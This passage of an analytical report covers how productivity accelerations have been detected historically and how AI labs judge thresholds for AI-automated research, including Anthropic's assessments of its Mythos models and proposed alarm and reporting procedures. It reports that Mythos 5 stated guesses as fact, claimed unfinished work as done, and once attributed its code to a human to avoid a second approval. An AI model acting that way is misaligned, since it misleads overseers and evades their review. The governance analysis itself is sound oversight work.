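Measured productivity jumps 22% in the third year, though workers are only 10% more productive. Part of that 10% is a return on the 20 units of output forgone to invest in the redesign. If the redesign has to earn 25% of that investment each year to cover its upkeep and a normal profit, the return accounts for 5 of the 10 extra units, and the true gain in TFP is 5%.

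Brynjolfsson and colleagues estimated that counting the unrecorded investment associated with computer hardware and software would put American TFP in 2017 about 16% above its official level. They used stock prices to value this investment, so any error in investors' beliefs carries over into the estimate.

A dip alone is not evidence that gains will follow, because the example's figures for the first two years would have been the same if the redesign had been useless.

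### How long economists took to notice

American labor productivity growth averaged close to 3% a year from 1948 to 1973, 1.5% from 1973 to 1995, and about 3% again for some years afterward.

*Learning and Shifts in Long-Run Productivity Growth* (Edge, Laubach and Williams, 2004) collected forecasters' estimates of long-run growth from the time. The table shows those from the Congressional Budget Office (CBO), the White House's Council of Economic Advisers (CEA) and a survey of professional forecasters. The last row gives the growth rate for 1996 as the government then reported it.

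| Published early in | 1995 | 1997 | 1998 | 1999 | 2000 | 2001 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CBO | 1.3% | 1.2% | 1.5% | 1.8% | 2.3% | 2.7% |
| CEA | 1.2% | 1.2% | 1.3% | 1.3% | 2.0% | 2.3% |
| Professional forecasters | 1.6% | 1.4% | 1.5% | 1.7% | 2.4% | 2.5% |
| Reported growth in 1996 | – | 0.7% | 1.3% | 2.5% | 2.7% | 2.5% |

Forecasters barely changed their estimates of productivity growth until 1999, then raised them within about a year. Their delay was understandable, because the figures available in early 1997 showed productivity slowing down. Some of the jump in 2000 came from new statistical methods, which raised measured growth both before and after 1995. Edge and colleagues applied a simple forecasting rule to the figures as they stood in 2004, and its estimate rose only from 1.7% in 1995 to 1.9% in 2000. With the figures available at the time, it rose from 1.3% to 1.9%. Forecasters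 therefore reached a roughly correct conclusion partly because the official figures for earlier years had been revised.

The best-known skeptic was Robert Gordon of Northwestern University. Nordhaus (2002) summarizes Gordon's argument that, after corrections for computers, the business cycle and changes in measurement, productivity had not rebounded outside the computer industry. Gordon attributed about half of the acceleration to the business cycle, since output per hour usually rises when demand is strong and companies work their staff harder.

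Kahn and Rich (2003), in *Tracking the New Economy*, found a weakness in Gordon's argument. To estimate how much of the rise is cyclical, an economist has to know how far output is above its long-run trend. If the trend has sped up, output is closer to it and the cyclical part is smaller. Gordon's result therefore depended on an assumption about whether the trend had sped up, which was the question in dispute. The optimists' case also relied on such an assumption, and productivity data alone fitted both accounts.

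In 2000, Stephen Oliner and Sichel, then at the Federal Reserve, estimated that the use of information technology and the production of computers accounted for about two thirds of a one-point rise in productivity growth between the first and second halves of the 1990s. Sichel had earlier used essentially the same method and found that computers contributed little to growth, but companies had since bought far more equipment. Gordon could accept much of the computer-production part, so the dispute narrowed to whether the companies that used computers had also become more efficient. Kevin Stiroh later found gains in the industries that used computers too.

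Gordon's own estimate of the long-run growth rate rose from 1.85% in 1999 to 2.25% in 2000 and 2.5% in 2003.

### How many years a test needed

Edge and colleagues report that a typical year's departure from trend was roughly 1.5 percentage points, about as large as the shifts themselves. If the departures are independent, the average of n years has a standard error of 1.5/√n points, so a 1.5-point shift reaches two standard errors after four years on average, even for someone who knows the old trend and the date of the change.

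Forecasters, who knew neither, behaved as if they followed a rule:

new estimate = old estimate + 0.115 × (latest growth − old estimate)

The weight of 0.115 suits a trend whose typical yearly change is about an eighth the size of the noise. If the trend shifted from 1.5% to 3%, the estimate would be about 1.8% after two years, 2.2% after five and 2.6% after ten. It would take 5.7 years to reflect half the increase. A weight of 0.22 halves that time, but Edge and colleagues found that it produced estimates much more volatile than those forecasters published.

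Tracking other data series alongside productivity can shorten the wait to detect an acceleration. Kahn and Rich's *Tracking Productivity in Real Time* adds hourly pay and consumer spending per hour worked, because growth theory implies that both follow the same long-run trend as productivity. If all three series had equally large, independent noise, averaging them would cut the wait from four years to sixteen months. The real gain is smaller, because an error in a price index can affect all three.

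Their model assumes that the economy switches between a fast trend (2.9%) and a slow one (1.3%) and calculates the probability of each. Using the data available in each past year, it would have detected the 1990s acceleration within two years. Their 2003 paper adds that only data through the end of 1999 made the switch fairly certain, which is closer to four years after the usual starting date of 1995. They also built the model already knowing that such a switch had happened.

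The model did badly on its next test. In 2005 it began to signal a return to slow growth. The government then revised its pay figures upward, the signal faded, and in November 2006 Kahn and Rich wrote that the fast trend was intact. Economists now generally think that trend had already ended, so the 2005 signal was probably correct. Syverson (2026), in *Understanding AI and Productivity*, dates the boom to 1995–2004 and estimates that growth in the 2010s was about half as fast. *The Slowdown in US Productivity Growth* (2016) notes that opposite views of the trend have seemed plausible within a short time of each other, which suggests that the trend changes often, is hard to identify at the time, or both.

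Economists were also slow to notice the slowdown of the 1970s. The Council of Economic Advisers estimated long-run productivity growth at 2.8% in 1971, 2.4% in 1974 and 2.1% in 1977. It didn't lower its estimate to 1.5% until 1979, six years after the slowdown began. A deep recession in the middle of those years made weak productivity easy to dismiss as temporary. Many economists think the delay led policymakers to overestimate how much the economy could produce and keep interest rates too low, which contributed to double-digit inflation.

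### Internet traffic that doubled every 100 days

In the late 1990s, executives, journalists and government officials repeated the claim that internet traffic was doubling every 100 days, or growing more than twelvefold a year. The US Commerce Department included it in a 1998 report on the digital economy. Kerry Coffman and Andrew Odlyzko of AT&T checked the claim against what data they could find from network operators, and found that traffic had roughly doubled each year in the early 1990s and was doing so again from 1997.

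The claim had once been nearly true. In 1995 and 1996, as the web reached the general public, traffic grew about a hundredfold in two years, doubling about every 110 days. People kept quoting the rate after the burst had ended. Over the four years from the end of 1996, doubling every year multiplies traffic by 16, while doubling every 100 days multiplies it by about 25,000.

Few outsiders could check the claim about traffic growth. The government-funded network that had published the best traffic statistics closed in 1995, and the private companies that replaced it kept most of their statistics secret. WorldCom, whose subsidiary UUNET ran one of the largest networks, was a main source of the claim and benefited from it. A competitor whose traffic only doubled each year could easily conclude that it was losing customers and needed to build more.

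Simple arithmetic would have raised doubts. Even if the number of users had grown tenfold in those four years, each would have had to generate 2,500 times as much data for traffic to grow 25,000-fold. Most home users still had telephone modems, whose speed had only about doubled.

Telecom companies borrowed heavily to lay fiber, and much of it was still unused when the boom collapsed. Global Crossing and WorldCom went bankrupt in 2002. The traffic claim was one of several causes. Deregulation and easy credit also encouraged building, new equipment multiplied the capacity of each fiber, and WorldCom had committed accounting fraud. But yearly doubling could not have justified investment plans that depended on the faster rate.

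The estimate that agent spending at OpenAI doubled every month in the summer of 2026 could mislead people in the same way if quoted without its dates.

### AI in the national figures

Investment in AI has already overtaken the telecom boom. In *The AI Boom's Two Engines* (2026), Jason Furman, a Harvard economist who advised President Obama, puts spending on data centers and their equipment at about 2.5% of US GDP. He estimates that the buildout had raised GDP by only about 0.3% by the third quarter of 2026, because most of the equipment is imported. That increase comes from the spending itself and would be the same if the finished data centers made nobody more productive. Furman also sees signs of a productivity gain but calls them "debatable and not large".

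*AI真的提高了生产力了吗* (冯, 2026) reports rough numbers that Furman gave in July. Labor productivity had grown 2.1% a year since the end of 2019, and AI had perhaps added 0.5 percentage points in total. Total growth over that period was about 14%, so AI's share of it would be under 4%.

Furman also described three groups of companies. Some have hired people to work out how to use AI and have become less productive for now, most haven't really adopted it, and perhaps 10% have made large gains. Average productivity can hide these differences. If 10% of companies gained 15%, 30% lost 3% and the rest stayed the same, the average would rise by only 0.6%.

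Federal Reserve economists Carollo, Crane and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence and the U.S. Economy*, also judge AI's effect on aggregate productivity to be small so far and think the recent pickup probably has causes that predate generative AI. Fortune (2026) describes other Fed research that found solid growth in labor productivity but little in total factor productivity (TFP). Extra equipment can produce this gap. If capital earns a third of national income and capital per hour worked grows 5%, labor productivity rises by about 1.7% with no gain in TFP.

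Brynjolfsson offers the most optimistic reading. In February 2026, he argued that productivity growth had doubled in 2025 and that the economy was entering the "harvest phase" of the J-curve (Ma, 2026, *One of Stanford’s original AI gurus says productivity liftoff has begun*). On this view, companies spent the early 2020s on investments that the statistics missed, and the returns are now arriving. The argument has force because official figures would understate AI's benefits in this way, and weak TFP growth so far can't refute it.

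The doubling is harder to accept. The Nightly's *AI productivity boom stalls despite GDP growth and rising generative AI adoption* gives an early estimate of about 1.9% for 2025, slightly below the long-run average. CSIS's *America's Unproven Productivity Boom, and the Cost of Misreading the Data* argues that a recent growth rate of roughly 2.5% no longer looks like a technology boom after adjusting for hours worked or how intensively companies use workers and equipment. The pandemic is also a reason for caution. Measured productivity rose and then fell sharply, and Syverson thinks this was mostly due to changes in composition and utilization.

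Brynjolfsson has bet Gordon that productivity growth will average more than 1.8% a year from the start of 2020 to the end of 2029, according to *AI-driven Productivity Growth Is Here. And It's Just Getting Started*. Based on Furman's July figure, Brynjolfsson is ahead and will win if growth averages more than about 1.2% from mid-2026 on. But the bet counts growth from any cause, so winning it wouldn't show that AI was responsible.

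An acceleration will take a long time to show up clearly in national data. Furman's preferred forecast is that labor productivity growth will rise from 1.5% to about 2.5%. If the data are as noisy as in the earlier episodes, a rise of one percentage point would take nine years to reach two standard errors, and a rise of half a point would take 36. National data are even less useful for measuring the pace of AI research. AI companies employ a tiny share of the workforce, so their researchers could double their pace long before the rest of the economy produced more as a result.

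### What carries over to a single company

An AI company can avoid some of these delays. It can count experiments every day, while the government publishes productivity figures each quarter. It can also ask its researchers what changed, and test a new tool on half its teams. A change in research pace may also be much larger than 1.5 percentage points a year, which would shorten the time to detect it more than frequent data does.

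The J-curve applies almost unchanged to companies. If ten of a hundred researchers spend six months building tools for agents, experiments per researcher will probably fall, then rebound when the ten return to research. That rebound can look like an acceleration. Unlike a national statistics office, a company can record how much time staff spend building such tools and report research throughput with and without those staff.

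Gordon's problem with the business cycle also arises with chip supply. A company that has just received a large shipment of chips will run more experiments for a while. To measure how much of the rise is due to the chips, analysts need to know how many experiments researchers would have run without the shipment, which depends on whether research has sped up.

Comparing groups gives weaker evidence inside a company than across industries. If each of David and Wright's 14 industry groups had been equally likely to speed up or slow down, independently of the others, the chance of at least 13 speeding up would have been less than one in a thousand. Under the same assumptions, the chance of all four research teams in a company speeding up is one in sixteen. Teams also share managers, code and computing power, so their results are less independent than those of separate industries.

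A company cannot easily copy Kahn and Rich's method either. They knew from theory that pay and consumer spending should follow productivity, and they had data from 1947 onward that included both fast and slow growth. No comparable theory links lines of code to experiments or capability scores, and most AI companies' records cover a year or two in which almost everything was growing. Pay at these companies depends heavily on competition for a few researchers, so it is a poor measure of how much the average researcher produces.

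Reorganizations further shorten the already short history. A change in statistical methods altered measured US growth in the 1990s even though the country's borders stayed the same. A company may merge teams, redefine who counts as a researcher and replace its main tools within one year, which can leave only a few comparable months on either side of a suspected acceleration.

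## Deciding when the evidence justifies an alarm

A company with a year or two of usable records can't wait until it is as certain as economists eventually became about the 1990s acceleration. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind have each defined levels of AI-driven research at which they would take extra precautions, and someone at each company has to decide whether the evidence shows that it has reached one.

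### The thresholds in force

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), which took effect on July 8, sets a threshold that the company's models can cross in two ways. One is the ability to replace all of its research scientists and research engineers at no more than five times their cost. The other is an actual or expected doubling of the pace of AI progress, if automated research is plausibly a substantial cause and the trend seems likely to lead to further acceleration.

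Doubling the pace of progress means making two years of progress in one. Doubling researchers' productivity does not by itself count. In Anthropic's example, computing power and algorithmic efficiency each improve threefold in a normal year, for a combined ninefold gain, so a year at double the pace would bring an 81-fold gain.

The threshold for an alarm depends heavily on which years count as normal. Anthropic (2026) notes in the policy's change log that the February version referred to progress from 2018 to 2024. The current version requires double the pace the company would expect without much help from AI, and also double the fastest pace it has sustained without such help over at least three model generations. On the public ECI, doubling the slope from before the 2024 bend gives 16.6 points a year, which the industry nearly reached after adopting a new training method. Doubling the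 slope since the bend gives 31 points a year. The later baseline isolates AI's effect better, but progress must be much faster to trigger an alarm.

OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, updated in April 2025, sets two levels. A model reaches the "High" level if it helps as much as giving every OpenAI researcher a very good mid-career engineer as an assistant, compared with 2024. The "Critical" level is fully automated AI research. OpenAI would recognize it by either a superhuman research agent or a generation's worth of improvement in a fifth of the time it took in 2024, with that pace sustained for several months.

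The September 2025 version of Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework also has two levels. A model reaches the first if its use has made AI progress substantially faster than in the past, and the second if it can fully automate the work of any Google team focused on improving AI, at roughly the same cost.

| Threshold | What someone would have to measure | Whether anyone can measure it |
|---|---|---|
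| Anthropic, replacing staff | Whether AI could do all the research jobs | Partly, by testing it on problems the staff have solved |
| Anthropic, doubled pace | The pace of progress, and what it would be without AI | The pace roughly, AI's share only by estimate |
| OpenAI, High | Researchers' output compared with 2024 | Poorly, because few researchers still work as they did then |
| OpenAI, Critical | The time a generation of improvement takes | Yes, once OpenAI fixes what a generation is |
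| Google DeepMind, acceleration | The pace compared with the past, and AI's part in it | The pace roughly, but "substantially" has no number |
| Google DeepMind, automation | Whether AI could do a whole team's work | Only by letting it try |

OpenAI's speed test is the easiest to apply but the least useful as a warning, because a company could triple its pace of research without reaching the test's threshold.

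### How Anthropic judged Mythos Preview

By April 2026, most of Anthropic's tests could no longer rule out that a model was speeding up research much. The company used to give each model a set of automated research tasks, reasoning that a model that failed them couldn't be having that effect. Mythos Preview passed the level that Anthropic equates with eight hours of skilled human work on every task. On one, which involved making a program run faster on an AI chip, it achieved a 399-fold speed-up, above the 300-fold that Anthropic equates with 40 hours of work. Passing these tasks removes one reason to doubt that a model can do research, but it isn't proof of that ability.

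The staff survey had only 18 respondents, and the slope ratio pointed upward. Anthropic concluded that Mythos Preview hadn't crossed the threshold mainly because its responsible scaling officer, the employee in charge of applying the policy, judged that the model was not close to replacing researchers, especially senior ones. The officer made this judgment after talking to staff and watching them work. Anthropic was less confident in its conclusion than it had been for any earlier model.

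A model might also speed up research a great deal without replacing anyone. Anthropic considers this unlikely because so much talent and computing power already go into improving models. It thinks a dramatic acceleration would require either very broad abilities or extreme specialized ones, and that staff would notice either. METR was less sure when it reviewed Anthropic's February report on an older model, Opus 4.6. It argued that progress could still become much faster if people chose the direction and AI did all the engineering, experiments and analysis.

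METR (2026) nevertheless accepted the February report's conclusion, partly because people outside Anthropic had used Opus 4.6 for months without any credible report of it automating a field of research. Such evidence isn't available for a model that only Anthropic's staff use.

Anthropic concedes that it is "inherently difficult" to show the basis for the officer's judgment, because the model does very well on any task defined clearly enough to become a formal test. Instead, it published examples of the model's failures and gave outside reviewers more detail. In one example, the user found four factual errors in a technical tutorial written by Mythos Preview, some of them after asking for a fact-check.

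This explains why the old tests stopped working, but outsiders still can't tell how the officer weighed successes against failures. A better check would be to give staff and the model the same research problems and have graders compare the results without knowing who produced them.

### Later determinations

In June Anthropic reached the same conclusion about Mythos 5. It drew its examples of failures from 886 everyday uses of the model. In 41 of them, the model stated an unchecked guess as fact, and in 16 it reported work as finished or checked when it wasn't. In one case it tried to attribute its code to a human so that the change would need one approval instead of two. These are serious faults in a researcher, but Anthropic gave no comparable rates for its human staff.

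Anthropic also relied on internal measures of how much AI speeds up its research, but withheld most of these measures for competitive reasons. The measures showed that AI helped more with engineering than with research judgment.

By August, Anthropic had a stronger internal model called Model 2. Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026) reported that the company saw signs of acceleration but wasn't slowing development broadly. According to SiliconANGLE, Anthropic said it still hadn't reached the threshold but was "less confident in this assessment" than before.

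The August report included a new test, CoBench, which gives models problems that Anthropic's staff have already solved and measures how often the models find the cause. *Anthropic Risk Report* (Mowshowitz, 2026) gives scores of 54.8% for Mythos Preview, 50.3% for Mythos 5 and 62.8% for Model 2. Anthropic thinks a model that could replace its research staff would score about 85%. Anthropic left out problems that Mythos Preview solves reliably, which lowers that model's score and could exaggerate Model 2's lead. Even so, CoBench improves on a survey of 18 people because Anthropic has said what score would worry it.

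METR's later finding that the pace had doubled shows that the threshold is ambiguous. If METR's central figures are right and AI caused 80% of the rise, then AI added 0.8 to an old pace of 1, and everything else added 0.2. That could meet the policy's wording, which requires a doubled pace with AI as a plausible and substantial cause. But in its system cards, Anthropic looks for a doubling attributable to AI, and 0.8 falls short of that. METR's figures are uncertain and cover only well-specified tasks, so they don't establish whether Anthropic crossed the threshold. Still, Anthropic should decide which reading it intends before better figures arrive.

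### What one signal is worth

Suppose research has a 10% chance of accelerating in a given quarter. A test catches 80% of accelerations and gives a false alarm in 10% of the quarters without one. Out of 1,000 quarters, 100 contain an acceleration, and the test catches 80 of them. It gives 90 false alarms in the other 900. So 80 of the 170 alarms, or 47%, are real.

A second test helps if its errors are independent of the first test's. If both use the same logs, a change in what the company records can set off both. For the third row of the table, suppose the second test goes off in 60% of the cases where the first gave a false alarm and in 90% of the cases where the first was right.

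| Evidence | Real accelerations | False alarms | Chance of a real acceleration |
|---|---|---|---|
| One alarm | 80 | 90 | 47% |
| Two alarms, independent errors | 64 | 9 | 88% |
| Two alarms from the same logs | 72 | 54 | 57% |
| One alarm, while an independent test stays quiet | 16 | 81 | 16% |

The last row is easy to forget. A company that publishes the metric that jumped but not the one that didn't can make a 16% chance look like 47%.

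These percentages depend heavily on the base rate, the chance of acceleration before anyone sees the test results. One alarm raises that chance to only 14% if the base rate is 2%, but to 77% if the base rate is 30%. Nobody has a good estimate of the base rate for AI research, so an analyst should report results for several base rates.

Separate logs don't guarantee independent errors. A large delivery of chips could raise both the number of experiments and the next model's capability score. Tests of both metrics would then detect a real acceleration, but neither would show that AI caused it. At least one piece of evidence has to test the cause, such as a trial in which half the teams get a new model early.

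### The costs of the two mistakes

Whether a 47% chance justifies action depends on the action. A response is worthwhile if:

chance of acceleration × harm prevented > chance of no acceleration × cost of a needless response

The lowest chance that justifies a response is therefore the response's cost divided by the sum of that cost and the harm the response would prevent. The table uses invented units.

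| Response | Cost if needless | Harm prevented if the acceleration is real | Justified above |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inquiry | 1 | 19 | 5% |
| Tighter limits on AI agents | 10 | 30 | 25% |
| Slowdown | 60 | 40 | 60% |

With these numbers, a single alarm justifies an inquiry and tighter limits on agents. Two independent alarms justify a slowdown, but two alarms from the same logs fall just short. The threshold for a slowdown depends on how much harm it would prevent, and better statistics can't resolve disagreements about that. Someone who thinks a runaway feedback loop would be catastrophic might put the harm prevented at 940 instead of 40. Their threshold would then fall to 6%, which is below the base rate, so they would want to slow down before any alarm.

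A slowdown at one company prevents less harm if its rivals carry on, and Anthropic gives this as a reason for rewriting its policy in February. Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* reports that the company had previously promised to stop training at a set threshold unless it could be certain of safety. It now promises to delay development as needed only if it has, or is about to have, a model past the automated-research threshold and has clear evidence that no competitor will soon have one. Competition is a good reason for one company not to slow down alone, but a weak one for not opening an inquiry or monitoring agents more closely, since those steps take few resources and would be useful whatever rivals did.

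Delay is harmful too, and in a feedback loop it becomes more harmful over time. Suppose the pace of research doubles every four months. The first four months bring nearly six months' worth of normal progress, the next four nearly a year's worth, and the four after that nearly two years' worth. Waiting for another quarter's data may be sensible early on, but it does much more harm later.

Mowshowitz quotes Anthropic as considering, in its most extreme scenario, an effective scale-up of between a thousandfold and ten billionfold within a year. The policy's example of a normal year is a ninefold scale-up, so this would be about three to ten years of progress in one. A doubled pace is meant as an early warning of this scenario, which is a reason to act on weaker evidence than a company would demand if it expected the pace to double and stay there.

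### A workable procedure

One way to limit both false alarms and missed accelerations is to use a sensitive test for minor responses and a strict one for disruptive ones. An inquiry could start when the metric crosses a limit that gives a false alarm once every few years on average, and a decision to slow down could require a limit that gives one only once every few decades.

| Stage | Trigger | Response |
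|---|---|---|
| Inquiry | One metric passes the sensitive limit | Check definitions, coverage, staffing and chips, and report within 30 days |
| Tighter control | The inquiry can't explain the change, or an independent metric agrees | Let agents start fewer tasks without approval, review more of their work, and tell the board and outside reviewers |
| Slowdown | Two independent metrics pass the strict limit, and AI is a likely cause | Delay large training runs or restrict the newest model's use in research until reviewers agree that the risk is under control |

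If staff can't explain the alarm within 30 days, the company moves to the next stage. This deadline prevents the inquiry from being used to delay action.

The company should write down its metrics, baselines, tests, limits and responses before the data come in, and give a copy to someone outside the company. That way, nobody can pick the starting month or percentile after seeing the chart. The company should also pair each main metric with one that nobody is rewarded for improving. METR recommended that Anthropic also track algorithmic efficiency and spending on research inputs, which could give earlier warning than a staff survey.

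Even a fixed test needs checking, because the hardware it runs on can affect the scores. One of Anthropic's tests measures how much a model can speed up the training of a small model. In June, Anthropic discovered that it had run this test on several types of processor. When it repeated the test on a single type, Opus 4.7's score rose from 35-fold to 51-fold while Opus 4.5's stayed at about 16-fold, so the apparent gain between the two models grew from 2.1-fold to 3.1-fold. Anthropic could correct this only because it could still run the old models.

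Thresholds will sometimes need rewording too. Mowshowitz accepts this but wants companies to require much stronger reasons for such changes, particularly when a model is about to cross the threshold. When a company rewords a threshold, it could judge the same evidence under both wordings and publish both results, so that readers can see whether the new wording changed the conclusion.

Anthropic's policy contains only part of such a procedure. The company says that earlier thresholds with milder responses might be sensible, but it hasn't set any for automated research. According to *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, by the AI governance research group GovAI, Anthropic commits at the current threshold to pursuing goals from its public safety roadmap, such as logging all critical development work and having AI search the logs for problems. OpenAI's framework is stricter at its Critical level, though that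 level is much harder to reach. There, the company would halt further development until it had specified adequate safeguards.

### Access and mandatory reporting

Anthropic publishes a risk report every three to six months, discloses where it has redacted material, and gives the unredacted version to at least 200 employees. The chief executive and the responsible scaling officer make the final decision.

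The rule on outside review has a serious gap because it doesn't require a review when Anthropic concludes, perhaps wrongly, that a model is below the automated-research threshold. Anthropic must commission one only if it concludes that a model crossed the threshold and also heavily redacts the report. The Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body that helps oversee the company, can ask for a review at any time, but Mowshowitz notes that it didn't do so for the August report. Anthropic sometimes allows more scrutiny than the rule requires, as it did when METR reviewed that report.

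Voluntary access comes with limits. For the February report, METR worked under a nondisclosure agreement, and Anthropic could have blocked publication, though it removed nothing. METR wants future agreements to let the company redact material but not block publication. It also received only summaries of Anthropic's follow-up conversations with staff who had given worrying survey answers. METR received the non-public material on March 6 and published on May 8, a month after Anthropic had announced a much stronger model. To check an alarm in time, reviewers would need continuous access to the raw logs, past versions of each metric, and the code that calculates them.

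California's SB 53 already requires large developers to publish safety frameworks and regularly send the state summaries of their assessments of catastrophic risk from internal use. It doesn't require them to report consistent data over time on the pace of research. OpenAI's proposal for public tracking would go further, and so would Chan and colleagues' suggestion that companies report sensitive metrics confidentially to governments. Anthropic would like third parties, possibly under national regulation, to decide which developers must submit risk analyses and whether those analyses are good enough.

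Companies object that such figures would help competitors, which is a reasonable concern for chip allocations and research methods but a much weaker one for growth rates. A company could set each metric to 100 in a starting quarter and publish only the changes, while an auditor checked the underlying amounts. Even an index can reveal sensitive information, such as the date of a breakthrough, so regulators might let companies publish later as long as the regulators receive the figures immediately.

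The other objection is that reporting would take too much work. METR's study at Anthropic took about 11 weeks, and few companies could support that every quarter. But most activity metrics come from logs that companies already keep, so a short quarterly report should take far less work, and a full investigation would be needed only after an alarm. Anthropic also suggests letting one analysis cover many similar models and exempting smaller developers.

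If burdensome obligations took effect when a company's pace reached double the old one, a regulator that collected only a yes or no from each company would be unlikely to notice an estimate adjusted to stay below that threshold. If the regulator also had the monthly series and the right to recalculate the estimates, it could look for unexplained revisions and for estimates that are repeatedly just under double.
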